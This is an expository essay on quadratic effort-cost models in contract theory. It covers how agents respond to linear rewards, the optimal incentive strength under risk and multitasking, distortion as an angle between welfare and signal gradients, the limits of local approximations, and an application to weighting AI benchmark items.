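# Quadratic effort-cost models of how agents respond to rewards, and when local approximations fail

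## What is the quadratic effort-cost model, and how does the agent respond to a reward?

The quadratic effort-cost model comes from contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party can use payments to influence another's behaviour. The model gives a formula for how much, and in which direction, the rewarded party will change its behaviour when the reward depends on a measurement. Economists have applied it to wages, bonuses and commissions since the 1980s. More recently, computer scientists have applied it to people who adapt to scoring algorithms and to companies that take published tests into account when they build AI systems.

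A software company employs a support assistant to answer customers' questions. After each conversation, the customer gives a rating from 0 to 100, and the company decides to pay the assistant a few cents per rating point on top of her salary. The company is the *principal*, the party that sets the reward, and the assistant is the *agent*, the party that responds to it. The rating is the *measured signal*, the quantity the company uses to set her pay. The company actually wants customers whose problems stay solved and who renew their subscriptions. *Welfare* is the value of those outcomes.

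Suppose that before the bonus was introduced, the assistant spent six minutes of an ordinary ticket working out what had gone wrong (diagnosis) and two minutes on greetings, apologies and follow-up messages (rapport). These times are the *baseline*, which is what the agent does when the reward under study is zero. The model measures every change from this baseline.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) attributed the difficulty to two facts: the principal and agent want different things, and the principal measures performance imperfectly. Neither fact requires the agent to be a person. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that someone who writes a reward function for an AI system is in roughly the same position as someone who writes a contract, since both have to turn a goal into a rule that guides behaviour,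 and the rule leaves things out. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, a survey by Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), gives the example of a brand that pays an AI marketing agent based on profit or audience engagement, whereas providers today mostly charge by the token or by subscription.

The model uses five symbols. The numbers in the right-hand column are invented for illustration, as are the minutes and cents calculated from them below.

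| Symbol | Name | In the support example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Action: the agent's departures from the baseline, one entry per activity | Extra minutes of diagnosis, extra minutes of rapport |
| β | Reward strength: reward per unit of measured signal | 3 cents per rating point |
| m | Signal gradient: how much one more unit of each activity raises the signal, at the baseline | 1 point per minute of diagnosis, 3 per minute of rapport |
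| g | Welfare gradient: how much one more unit of each activity raises welfare, at the baseline | 20 cents per minute of diagnosis, 3 per minute of rapport |
| C | Cost matrix: how quickly departures become expensive for the agent | See below |

Near the baseline, the rating changes by mᵀa plus noise. Here mᵀa is the sum of each entry of m times the matching entry of a, so one extra minute of each activity raises the rating by 1 + 3 = 4 points. In the example, the two gradients point in rather different directions because customers reward mainly rapport, while the company benefits mainly from diagnosis.

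### Why the cost looks quadratic near the baseline

An assistant who earned three cents a point and faced no cost would keep talking to each customer indefinitely. She stops because of costs in a broad sense, such as tiredness, boredom, a growing queue, and the loss of time for things she would rather do. For an AI system in training, the cost can be an explicit penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. K(a) denotes the cost of a departure a. Nobody knows the full function K, for this assistant or for anyone else, but the model doesn't need it because of a general fact about smooth curves.

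The fact is the Taylor expansion. It rebuilds a smooth curve around one point out of simple pieces: the height of the curve at that point, plus its slope times the distance moved, plus half its curvature (the rate at which the slope itself changes) times the distance squared, plus terms in the distance cubed and beyond. Close to the point the later pieces hardly count, since a small number shrinks each time one multiplies it by itself. A tenth squared is a hundredth, and a tenth cubed is a thousandth. For the cost of extra diagnosis alone, the expansion around the baseline reads

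K(a) = K(0) + K′(0)·a + ½K″(0)·a² + smaller terms.

K(0) is the cost the assistant already bears at the baseline. It does not depend on a, so we can measure costs from there and set it to zero. The slope K′(0) is also zero, because she chose the baseline when there was no bonus. If the slope were positive, she would have been better off spending a little less time on diagnosis, and if it were negative, a little more. The first remaining term is ½K″(0)·a². If we write c for K″(0), the cost is about ½ca².

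Because the cost curve is flat at its minimum, very small departures cost almost nothing, so even a weak reward produces some response. With c = 2 cents per minute squared, a departure of a tenth of a minute costs a hundredth of a cent, a departure of one minute costs 1 cent, and a departure of three minutes costs 9 cents.

With several activities, the same argument gives K(a) ≈ ½aᵀCa, where C is the table of second derivatives of K at the baseline. For two activities, this is ½(C₁₁a₁² + 2C₁₂a₁a₂ + C₂₂a₂²). The diagonal entries C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each activity gets harder as the agent does more of it. The off-diagonal entry C₁₂ shows whether doing more of one activity makes the other harder.

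The true curve determines how quickly the discarded terms start to matter. If it were a² + 0.1a³, for example, the quadratic part would be 0.25 cents at half a minute and would leave out 0.0125 cents, or 5% of its own value. At two minutes it would be 4 cents and would leave out 0.8 cents, or 20%.

The slope is flat at the agent's usual level of effort when she could do either more or less, but she cannot spend fewer than zero minutes on anything. Suppose she never telephones customers after closing a ticket, because even the first minute of calling would cost her effort worth 2 cents. Then K′(0) = 2, the linear term stays, and a bonus worth less than 2 cents per minute of calling doesn't change what she does. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the standard reference for agents with several tasks, point out that when the first unit of effort already has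 a positive marginal cost, the principal must offer a reward of some minimum size to get any effort, and a reward of that size already exposes the agent to risk.

They did not think it was the usual case, though. Their main model drops the assumption that all work is unpleasant. A worker may enjoy the job up to a point and need incentives only to go past it. Marginal cost is zero at that point, which is the condition the Taylor argument needs. They also noted that earlier writers could ignore this baseline because, with a single task, the work an agent would do unpaid does not affect the best contract. With several tasks it can matter a great deal, because a reward for one task can reduce the work the agent was doing unprompted on another. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) calls the same starting point "bliss behavior" and models the cost of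 leaving it as quadratic.

### From the cost to the response

Start with diagnosis alone. If the assistant adds a minutes, the rating rises by ma, her bonus rises by βma, and her cost is ½ca². She wants a to make

βma − ½ca²

as large as possible. One more minute brings in βm. It costs her ca, the slope of the cost curve at the place she has reached. While βm exceeds ca she gains by going on, and once ca exceeds βm she has gone too far, so she stops where

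βm = ca.

This is the *first-order condition*, the requirement that at the agent's choice a small change brings no further gain. Dividing by c gives a* = βm/c, where a* is the agent's best choice. With β = 3, m = 1 and c = 2, she adds 1.5 minutes. Her bonus is 4.5 cents, and the extra effort costs her 2.25 cents. When the cost is exactly quadratic, the effort cost is half of the bonus for any values of β, m and c.

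Her salary does not affect her best choice, since she gets it regardless of what she does. Luck does not affect it either, as long as it is independent of her actions. For example, a customer in a foul mood lowers the rating and changes her pay, but if moods do not depend on what she does, her best choice stays the same. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's version of the model, this holds even for an agent who dislikes risk. With normally distributed noise of variance σ² and risk aversion r, she subtracts ½rβ²σ² from the value of the contract, and this amount does not depend on a. Risk does matter when the principal decides how large β should be.

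Now let her adjust both activities, with a cost matrix that has 2 in both diagonal places and 1 off the diagonal. The 1 means that each extra minute of rapport makes a further minute of diagnosis a cent more expensive, perhaps because both draw on the same patience. There is one first-order condition per activity, with marginal cost on the left and marginal reward on the right:

2a₁ + a₂ = 3 × 1 = 3 (diagnosis)

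a₁ + 2a₂ = 3 × 3 = 9 (rapport)

The first line gives a₂ = 3 − 2a₁. Substituting this into the second gives a₁ + 6 − 4a₁ = 9, so a₁ = −1 and a₂ = 5. The assistant spends one minute less on diagnosis and five more on rapport. She does less diagnosis even though the company pays for ratings and diagnosis raises them, because rapport pays three times as well and the extra rapport makes diagnosis more tiring. She now spends an average of five minutes per ticket on diagnosis and seven on rapport.

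In matrix form the agent maximises βmᵀa − ½aᵀCa. The first-order conditions, stacked up, are Ca = βm. To undo the multiplication by C, multiply both sides by its inverse C⁻¹, which gives the formula on which everything else rests:

a* = βC⁻¹m.

If every departure from the baseline costs the agent something (that is, C is positive definite), the inverse exists and the solution is a maximum. In the phone experiment of Björkegren and colleagues, people change their behaviour by C⁻¹ times the vector of weights that a published scoring rule puts on each behaviour. In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, by Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), the agent is an AI laboratory. A benchmark designer publishes a weight for each test item, and the laboratory responds by dividing its spending among pretraining, supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning. Its response is C⁻¹Aᵀv, where v holds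 the item weights, the matrix A records how much each kind of spending raises the score on each item, and Aᵀv takes the place of βm.

### What follows from the formula

Doubling β doubles every entry of a*. At 6 cents a point, the assistant spends two fewer minutes on diagnosis and ten more on rapport. If the formula held exactly, a company could run a one-week pilot at a single bonus rate and use multiplication to predict the response at any other rate. It would also know that the rating will go up, because the increase, mᵀa* = β·mᵀC⁻¹m, is positive whenever β is positive and C is positive definite. Here the rating rises by 14 points at 3 cents a point and by 28 at 6 cents.

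The principal's choice of β changes the size of the agent's response but not the mix of activities. At every bonus rate, the assistant gives up one minute of diagnosis for every five she adds to rapport. This matters most when the direction of the response is bad. The *linearised welfare* approximation ignores curvature and treats the change in welfare as gᵀa. With this approximation, a bonus of 3 cents a point loses the company 20 cents of diagnosis per ticket and gains it 15 cents of rapport. Ratings rise 14 points, but the company is 5 cents worse off before paying the bonus. At 6 cents a point it is 10 cents worse off, and no positive bonus on this rating does better than no bonus. The company can change the direction only by measuring something else, which changes m, or by making diagnosis easier, which changes C. When the direction is good, the principal still has to decide how strong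 the reward should be. The usual yardstick is *net surplus*, which is the welfare gain minus the agent's effort cost and, where risk counts, minus the cost of the risk she bears.

Lowering the cost of effort affects the agent's behaviour in the same way as raising the reward. Halving every entry of C doubles C⁻¹ and therefore a*, just as doubling β would. Replacing the assistant with a more capable one while keeping the same bonus therefore has the same effect on behaviour as raising the bonus, but the payment and effort cost differ. In the example with diagnosis alone, if c is halved to 1, the assistant spends 3 extra minutes, for which the company pays 9 cents and she bears 4.5 cents of effort. If β is doubled to 6 instead, she also spends 3 extra minutes, but the company pays 18 cents and she bears 9 cents of effort.

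Björkegren and colleagues built this equivalence into their model and then put a number on it. They installed an app that recorded phone use for 1,557 people in Kenya, and in randomly chosen weeks paid them to change one behaviour, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each text message sent, up to 250 shillings. Each person gets the same cost matrix divided by a personal number that the authors call gaming ability. They estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it 2.5 times easier to shift their behaviour than someone at the 10th. Under the formula, the same published rule would then move the first person 2.5 times as far as the second, in every behaviour at once. The ratio deserves some caution. The part of gaming ability that no survey answer explained was so noisy that the authors shrank it to 0.005 of its raw size, and the 2.5 presumably depends a good deal on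 that choice. The part they could tie to something observable was small: people who reported high technical skill found it about 10% easier. (These figures come from the 2020 version. The authors have since revised the paper, as Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*.)

Dividing the whole matrix by one number is also a strong assumption, because it means that greater ability lowers every effort cost by the same proportion. A tool that drafts warm messages might instead halve the assistant's effort cost for rapport and leave her cost for diagnosis unchanged. This would change the mix of effort she adds as well as the total. With no off-diagonal entries and both diagonal entries at 2, she adds 1.5 minutes of diagnosis and 4.5 of rapport. If the tool cuts the rapport entry to 1, she adds 1.5 minutes of diagnosis and 9 of rapport. If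 the agent gets better mainly at *manipulation*, meaning activity that raises the measured signal without producing the good that the principal wanted the signal to track, the same reward produces a worse mix than before.

The off-diagonal entries decide whether a reward for one activity drags others down or carries them along. Here is the assistant's response at 3 cents a point, with everything fixed except C₁₂:

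| C₁₂ | Change in diagnosis | Change in rapport | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +5 minutes | +7 minutes | +26 points |
| 0 | +1.5 | +4.5 | +15 |
| +1 | −1 | +5 | +14 |

A positive C₁₂ makes the activities *substitutes* in the agent's cost, and a negative one makes them *complements* (a thorough diagnosis might leave her with more to say to the customer). Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a teacher whose pupils are tested on basic skills but not on higher-order thinking. If the signal gradient is 1 for the tested activity and 0 for the untested one, and C₁₂ stays at +1, the response is β times (⅔, −⅓), so the teacher spends one minute less on higher-order thinking for every two minutes she adds to test preparation. With C₁₂ = −1, she would instead spend one minute more on it for every two she adds to preparation. The dispute over test-based pay is therefore partly about the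 sign of C₁₂, which usually hasn't been measured.

The cost matrix C is hard to measure, too. In the Kenyan data, paying for missed outgoing calls raised the number of texts people sent by about 4.2 for each cent of incentive, with a p-value of 0.058 (the paper's prose attributes this effect to missed *incoming* calls, but its table lists it under outgoing ones). A quadratic cost also implies a testable restriction. C is a matrix of second derivatives, whose order doesn't matter, so C and its inverse are symmetric. Each cent paid for texts should therefore change missed outgoing calls by as much as each cent paid for missed outgoing calls changes texts. The estimated effect of paying for texts is −0.05, but the 4.2 estimate is so imprecise that the gap is only weak evidence against symmetry. The off-diagonal entries were too noisy to use, so the paper sets them all to zero, and its simulations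 suggest that this reduces accuracy. With the off-diagonals dropped and the remaining costs overstated by a factor of two, the method's squared error rose from about 1.9 to 10.8. That was still far better than ordinary regression, which ignores the response altogether and had a squared error near 4,000 in the same simulation.

### Exactly quadratic, quadratic nearby, or just convenient

People who write down ½aᵀCa may be claiming any of three things, and the formula is worth more under some than under others.

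People who use a quadratic cost may mean that the cost is quadratic at every distance. The agent's response is then linear in β, so the pilot at one bonus rate is enough to predict the response at any other rate. This is a claim about the agent, and it can be false. Björkegren and colleagues rely on it. They estimate costs from weeks in which they paid for a single behaviour, then use those costs to predict what people will do under rules that reward several behaviours together.

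Or they may mean only that the cost is smooth and that ½aᵀCa is its leading term near the baseline, which is all the Taylor argument supports. The formula then gives the slope of the response at β = 0, and a prediction from it is a *local approximation*, one built from slopes and curvatures at the baseline and trustworthy only near it. For any smooth cost K and smooth signal s(a), the first-order condition is β∇s(a) = ∇K(a), where ∇ collects the slopes in each activity. As β rises slightly from zero, the left side grows by m per unit of β, and the right side grows by C times the movement in a. The curvature of s doesn't affect this first-order change because it is multiplied by β, which is zero at the baseline. So the initial response is C⁻¹m per unit of reward, for any smooth signal and any smooth cost with a proper minimum at the baseline.

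The response is less simple for larger rewards. Haupt and colleagues work through the general case in an appendix. The response to a small change in the reward is still an inverse curvature times a gradient, but both are now evaluated at the agent's current choice, and the curvature includes that of the signal as well as the cost. As the reward grows, these quantities change, and so does the mix of activities. The result also assumes that the agent has a single best choice, which moves continuously with the reward. *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (Galanti, Bookseller and Ray, 2025) gives a similar formula that applies at a strict local maximum of the agent's payoff. Neither formula gives the range of rewards over which the local approximation is accurate, so a principal who knew C and m exactly still could not tell whether it holds for a bonus of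 ten cents or only one cent.

The remaining possibility is that the quadratic was chosen because it makes the algebra tractable. Haupt and colleagues say they use it in their main text for exposition. Galanti and colleagues list quadratic costs among the restrictive assumptions that classical models need for closed-form answers, and offer a numerical method for cases where those assumptions fail. A convenient assumption is fine in a paper whose conclusions are qualitative, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the paper's closed formula to forecast what a particular agent will do at a particular bonus rate. Holmstrom and Milgrom did not need the quadratic for the basic response. They assumed a strictly convex cost (one whose slope keeps rising) and found that, for an agent already putting some effort into every task, effort responds to rewards through the inverse of the matrix of the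 cost's second derivatives.

### An agent with a fixed budget

The quadratic model does not fix the agent's total effort, so one activity can gain without another losing. Even when the activities were substitutes, the assistant's time on a ticket rose from eight minutes to twelve, and when they were complements, both activities grew. In informal talk about incentives, people often assume instead that the agent has a fixed number of hours to divide, so that more time on the rewarded activity must mean less on another.

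Suppose the company fixes the ticket at eight minutes, so that a₁ + a₂ = 0, and the cost matrix has 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The agent now maximises 3(a₁ + 3a₂) − a₁² − a₂² with a₁ = −a₂. This simplifies to 6a₂ − 2a₂², which is largest at a₂ = 1.5. She moves 1.5 minutes from diagnosis to rapport, whereas without the limit she would have added 1.5 minutes to diagnosis and 4.5 to rapport. Her response is still proportional to β, but it now depends on the difference between the two signal gradients, 3 − 1. If both activities raised the rating equally, no bonus would change how she divides her time.

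Unlike that agent, the one Holmstrom and Milgrom studied does not care how she divides her time, because her cost depends only on the total attention she supplies. Moving a minute from one activity to another leaves her cost unchanged, so all four entries of C are equal, C has no inverse, and the formula a* = βC⁻¹m does not apply. Without a reward, she is willing to divide her time however the principal likes, but even the smallest reward for one activity draws all her attention to it. In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best linear contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even when the contractor does not mind risk. If the contractor instead had a quadratic cost with an invertible C, a small bonus would reduce courtesy only slightly.

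An agent who chooses from a short list of actions also does not respond in proportion to the reward. In the running example of Dütting and colleagues, the agent receives a share of what the principal gets and has three actions, which cost him 0, 1 and 2 and bring the principal 0, 4 and 6 on average. He does nothing when his share is below one quarter, takes the middle action when it is between one quarter and one half, and takes the third when it is above one half. A principal who tried shares of 30% and 45% would see identical behaviour and might well conclude that this agent does not respond to money, even though a share just above 50% would change his action.

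## How strong should the reward be if welfare changes in proportion to effort?

Once the support company knows how its assistant will respond to a bonus, it still has to choose the rate. In the version of the example where extra rapport does not make diagnosis more tiring (C₁₂ = 0), a bonus of 3 cents a rating point leads the assistant to add 1.5 minutes of diagnosis and 4.5 of rapport. With welfare gradients of 20 cents a minute for diagnosis and 3 cents for rapport, the company gains 30 + 13.5 = 43.5 cents a ticket. The extra effort costs the assistant 22.5 cents, leaving a net surplus of 21 cents. At 6 cents a point, the gain doubles to 87 cents but the effort cost quadruples to 90, so the company and the assistant together are 3 cents worse off than with no bonus.

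The general formula comes from putting the response a* = βC⁻¹m into each part of the surplus. The welfare gain gᵀa becomes βgᵀC⁻¹m. In the effort cost ½aᵀCa, one C cancels against one C⁻¹, which leaves ½β²mᵀC⁻¹m. If the agent has risk aversion r and the signal has noise variance σ², she also bears a risk cost of ½rβ²σ². The net surplus is therefore

S(β) = βgᵀC⁻¹m − ½β²(mᵀC⁻¹m + rσ²).

The gain grows in proportion to β and the costs grow with its square, so for small rewards the gain dominates and for large ones the costs do. Setting the slope of S to zero gives the best reward strength:

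β* = gᵀC⁻¹m / (mᵀC⁻¹m + rσ²).

Leaving risk aside, the best rate for the assistant is 14.5/5 = 2.9 cents a point. The surplus curve is flat at its top, so a rate one cent too high or too low loses only 2.5 cents a ticket out of about 21.

The bonus does not appear in S because it only moves money from the company to the assistant. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to simplify the problem. Her salary can divide the surplus between the two parties in any way without affecting her behaviour, so both should want the β that makes the total largest. This holds only if her salary can go down as well as up. If the company cannot cut her salary, pays only for points above her usual rating and counts only its own money, it maximises βgᵀC⁻¹m − β²mᵀC⁻¹m, and its best rate is half as high, at 1.45 cents.

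### How much risk lowers the best rate

The formula is simplest when there is one activity and the signal measures exactly what the principal values, so that m = g = 1. With effort cost ½ca², it becomes

β* = (1/c) / (1/c + rσ²) = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

Holmstrom and Milgrom give this result for tasks that don't interact, as the benchmark for their multitask theory. With no risk cost, β* is 1 and the agent receives the full value she adds. If rcσ² is 1, she receives half. A high c also lowers the rate, because when the agent hardly responds to money, the principal gains little from making her bear more risk. Galanti and colleagues checked their numerical method against the known answer to the same linear-quadratic model.

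How much risk matters depends heavily on whether the noise averages out. Suppose the assistant has $100,000 of wealth and a fairly ordinary dislike of risk, which puts r at about 0.00002 per dollar, or 0.0000002 per cent. If the ratings of single tickets scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 20 points, σ² is 400 and rσ² is 0.00008. This is negligible next to the 5 it is added to in the denominator, because high and low ratings cancel out over thousands of tickets. But suppose the noise comes from a bad software release that lowers every rating in the year by the same amount. Over 10,000 tickets, a shared shock with the same standard deviation makes the risk term 10,000 times larger per ticket. This raises the term to 0.8 and lowers the best rate from 2.9 cents to 2.5.

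### Distortion as an angle

Economists first studied the noise in performance measures and only later asked whether they measure the right thing. *Performance Measure Properties* (2007) traces the change to the multitask model of 1991, which led to formal work on distortion and manipulation, starting with George Baker in 1992. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe Baker's early model as one in which imperfect proxies lead the agent to put effort into the wrong situations, so the best incentives are weaker than standard theory predicts, even if the agent is risk-neutral. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) reduced the quality of a performance measure to two parameters, distortion and risk.

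In the quadratic model, distortion is an angle. To see why, start with the best result the principal could hope for. If she could pay for each activity directly at its value to her, the agent would choose C⁻¹g and the surplus would be ½gᵀC⁻¹g. With a single signal and no risk, putting β* back into S gives ½(gᵀC⁻¹m)²/(mᵀC⁻¹m). Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the attainable surplus that the best reward earns:

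(gᵀC⁻¹m)² / [(gᵀC⁻¹g)(mᵀC⁻¹m)] = cos²θ.

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The expression above is the square of that ratio, with C⁻¹ inserted in the middle of every product. Inserting C⁻¹ stretches the space so that activities the agent can change with little effort count for more. In this stretched space, θ is the angle between what the principal values and what the signal measures. If g and m point the same way, the best reward achieves the full possible welfare gain. If they are at right angles, it achieves none of it and β* is zero. Beyond a right angle, β* is negative.

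The length of m doesn't affect the share. If the company rescaled its ratings from 0–100 to 0–10, each entry of m would fall to a tenth of its value, β* would rise tenfold, and the assistant would behave as before. A stronger reward can compensate for a small m, but not for one that points in the wrong direction.

Risk enters as a separate factor. The share becomes

cos²θ × mᵀC⁻¹m / (mᵀC⁻¹m + rσ²),

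so distortion and risk each take their own cut. This lets a principal compare two imperfect measures. Suppose that customer ratings are precise but at 60 degrees to what the company wants, and contract renewals point in exactly the right direction but are so noisy that the risk factor is one half. The ratings earn at most a quarter of the attainable surplus, and the renewals earn half. In this case the noisy measure is twice as good.

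As a smaller example, let g = (1, 1), m = (1, 0) and C be the identity matrix. The two activities contribute equally to welfare and have the same effort cost, but the signal measures only the first. With no risk, β* = 1 and the agent chooses a = (1, 0). Welfare rises by 1 and the effort cost is ½, so the surplus is ½. If the principal could reward both activities, the agent would choose (1, 1), for a welfare gain of 2, an effort cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. The best reward based on the signal therefore achieves half of the possible surplus, which matches cos²45° = ½, since the angle between g and m is 45 degrees.

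### When activities compete, the best reward is weaker

If the activities are instead substitutes, with C₁₂ = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the inverse matrix has 4/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 off it. The response per unit of reward is therefore (4/3, −2/3), so the agent reduces the unmeasured activity by half a unit for every unit she adds of the measured one. Then gᵀC⁻¹m = 2/3 and mᵀC⁻¹m = 4/3, and β* falls to 0.5. She then chooses (2/3, −1/3), welfare rises by 1/3, effort costs 1/6 and the surplus is 1/6. This is a quarter of the attainable surplus of 2/3. Although the signal and the welfare gradient are unchanged, the angle between them, measured using C⁻¹, widens from 45 to 60 degrees.

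For this pair of gradients, β* is 1 − C₁₂ and the share is half of that:

| C₁₂ | Best reward β* | Share of attainable surplus |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5% |

This is the core of Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for weak incentives. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even though good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to money. Risk alone did not seem to explain it. In their teacher example, where the tests miss higher-order thinking, the best rate for test scores is

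β* = (g₁ − g₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)],

which is the general formula with m = (1, 0). The term subtracted in the numerator is the value of the thinking skills that the reward drives out. When the activities are complements, C₁₂ is negative and the term raises the rate instead, because each hour of test preparation brings some of the other teaching with it. So the right strength of a reward depends on activities that the reward never mentions.

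The numerator can also be negative. If higher-order thinking were worth three times as much as basic skills in the example with C₁₂ = 0.5, β* would be −0.5, and the school would have to charge the teacher for good test results. When rapport made diagnosis more tiring, the support company's best rate was −5/14, a deduction of about a third of a cent from the assistant's pay for each rating point. Few employers could make that work, since an assistant can lower her own ratings by being rude. Holmstrom and Milgrom likewise point out that if the agent can reduce measured performance at no cost, a negative reward is useless and the best rate is zero, even when the measure is perfectly accurate and the principal wants more of the measured activity.

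Holmstrom and Milgrom also pointed out that a principal can encourage an unmeasured activity without measuring it, by reducing the reward for competing tasks or removing them. In the example with C₁₂ = 0.5, suppose the principal gives the two activities to different people and each person's own cost curve stays the same. Rewarding the measured activity no longer harms the other, so β* returns to 1 and the surplus rises from 1/6 to 1/2. In their theory of job design, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend this kind of split, with the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

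Their evidence comes from contracts that firms had already chosen. Electronics firms tended to sell through their own employees, rather than independent agents on commission, in districts where they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. The explanation is that a franchisee also owns the long-term value of the business and will look after it, whereas a manager with a strong sales bonus might neglect it. With a general quadratic cost, the theory predicts a smaller commission for the employee, but not necessarily zero. The patterns fit the theory, but these studies did not measure C₁₂, and firms have other reasons to franchise.

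### Leaving out the effort cost

The analysis above counts the agent's effort as a loss to society, but some designers have reason not to. A regulator may not care how much a company spends to comply, and when the agent is an AI system in training, the effort cost may be a KL penalty that causes nobody hardship. If risk doesn't count either, the only thing left to maximise is the linearised welfare gain, βgᵀC⁻¹m, which is proportional to β. If gᵀC⁻¹m is positive, raising the reward always increases this gain, so there is no best rate.

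For the assistant with C₁₂ = 0, each cent of bonus per point adds 14.5 cents of welfare per ticket. At a dollar a point, the formula predicts that she adds 50 minutes of diagnosis and 150 of rapport, which raises welfare by $14.50 per ticket. It also predicts that her rating rises by 500 points, though the scale stops at 100. If her usual rating is 70, the predicted rating reaches 100 at 6 cents a point, and the linear signal fails beyond that. Counting risk but not effort hardly helps, since the risk term of 0.00008 from the single-ticket noise gives a best rate of about $1,800 a point.

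A designer who maximises linearised welfare will therefore always choose a reward outside the region where she had reason to trust the linear approximation, because the approximation omits the curvature that would limit the reward. For example, extra diagnosis is no longer worth 20 cents a minute once the fault has been found.

Counting the effort cost gives a finite answer, but the answer can still lie outside that region. In the example with diagnosis alone, where g = 20, m = 1 and c = 2, the best rate is 20 cents a point, and the assistant responds with ten extra minutes on top of her usual six. The value of a minute measured at six minutes is unlikely to still apply at sixteen. The problem gets worse as the stakes rise, since doubling every entry of g doubles both β* and the distance she moves. The formulas for β* and a* don't specify the range within which they are accurate, so the designer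 has to use other information to set a limit.

### Why a fixed amount per point?

The formula for β* also assumes a linear reward, which pays the same amount for each additional point. The company could instead pay $300 at the end of any month in which the average rating exceeds 80. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, gave the main theoretical reason to prefer a linear reward, which is that an agent with many ways to act can exploit a complicated rule. With the $300 bonus, an assistant has little reason to work hard in the last week if her average is already 88, or if it is 60 and she is unlikely to reach 80. A fixed amount per point gives her the same reason to work on the last day as on the first.

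Holmström and Milgrom modeled an agent who adjusts her effort continuously as she watches her results accumulate. They found that the best contract keeps her effort constant and pays a linear function of the final total. In their 1991 paper, they admitted that two assumptions of the simpler model, a linear wage and a single choice of effort, look arbitrary, but explained that the two exactly offset each other. They thought the model best suited to pay over short periods, such as piece rates or commissions over a month or a year, but said they would apply it more widely because it was so easy to use.

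The result needs strong assumptions. Edmans and Gabaix (2009), in *Tractability in Incentive Contracting*, list four: exponential utility (a dislike of risk that doesn't change with wealth), an effort cost that works like a deduction from pay, normally distributed noise, and continuous time. The first two ensure that a good month does not change how the agent behaves in the next one. Continuous time matters too. They cite work by Holger Mueller showing that linear contracts stop being optimal if the agent can adjust only at separate moments, however many there are.

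The accounting theorist Thomas Hemmer objects in a preliminary draft, *Aggregation and Convexity in the Provision of Dynamic Incentives* (2017), that linear contracts do not look much like real ones. Many real contracts include stock options, whose payoff curves upward. A linear contract with normal noise also implies that the agent must sometimes pay the principal, with no limit on the amount. Neither her savings nor the law is likely to allow this. In Hemmer's view, linear pay may be a good local approximation to real contracts but leaves part of them out.

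Edmans and Gabaix defend simple contracts using a different assumption, that the agent sees each period's noise before she acts. The contract therefore has to give her the right incentive at every possible outcome, rather than only on average as in the usual model. This requirement almost completely determines the contract's slope. Pay is linear for any distribution of noise and a wide range of attitudes to risk if her effort cost is equivalent to a loss of money, but it can be nonlinear if the cost takes another form.

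Hemmer thinks that this approach assumes too much. Few managers know how all the uncertainty will turn out before they act, and he argues that the approach ends up assuming that the principal always wants the most productive action. Edmans and Gabaix defend that last assumption for chief executives, whose decisions affect a whole company, because the benefits of their effort are much larger than its cost and the cost of the risk they bear. But β* is found by trading off those same benefits and costs, so their result supports a linear *shape* in some settings without supporting the formula for the slope. Haupt and colleagues mention another defence of linear contracts, Gabriel Carroll's result that they are robust when the designer doesn't know the agent's technology.

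### Weighting the questions in an AI benchmark

Haupt and colleagues apply the same calculation to AI benchmarks, where the designer chooses a whole list of rewards at once. A benchmark usually averages its test items with equal weight. They ask what the weights should be, given how the laboratory responds. Its response to item weights v is C⁻¹Aᵀv, as before, and A turns spending into item scores, so the scores rise by AC⁻¹Aᵀv. They call the matrix AC⁻¹Aᵀ *improvability* and write it M. If society values the items with weights w, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise in the scores, the net surplus is

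wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − ½r·vᵀΣv,

and it is largest at

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw.

With one item of improvability x and noise variance s, this is v* = w·x/(x + rs). The best weight equals the item's social value w if scores are precise, and is lower if they are noisy or the item is hard to improve. Suppose two items are equally valuable and equally improvable (w = 1 and x = 1 for each), no spending helps both, r is 1, and the noise variances are 0.25 and 1. The best weights are then 0.8 and 0.5. If instead a single kind of spending raises both items equally, the best weights are 1.33 and 0.33. The precise item's weight now exceeds its own social value because a laboratory's spending on that item also improves the noisy one.

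Applying the rule requires w, M and Σ. Haupt and colleagues looked for each in public data, using the items in OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice tests for language models.

The paper's welfare measure uses a survey in which 1,500 workers said how much they wanted AI to automate particular tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model then matched each test item to the five kinds of work it was most relevant to. The model's rankings agreed only moderately with those of two human annotators, about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The measure deliberately reflects workers' views of welfare, and the paper acknowledges that it leaves out consumers, safety and much else.

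They measured improvability with a family of 4-billion-parameter models, varying the number of pretraining tokens, finetuning examples or reinforcement learning prompts one at a time. They fitted a straight line for each item and divided the price of each input by the slope to get dollars per unit of improvement. They measured noise by comparing eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in random seed.

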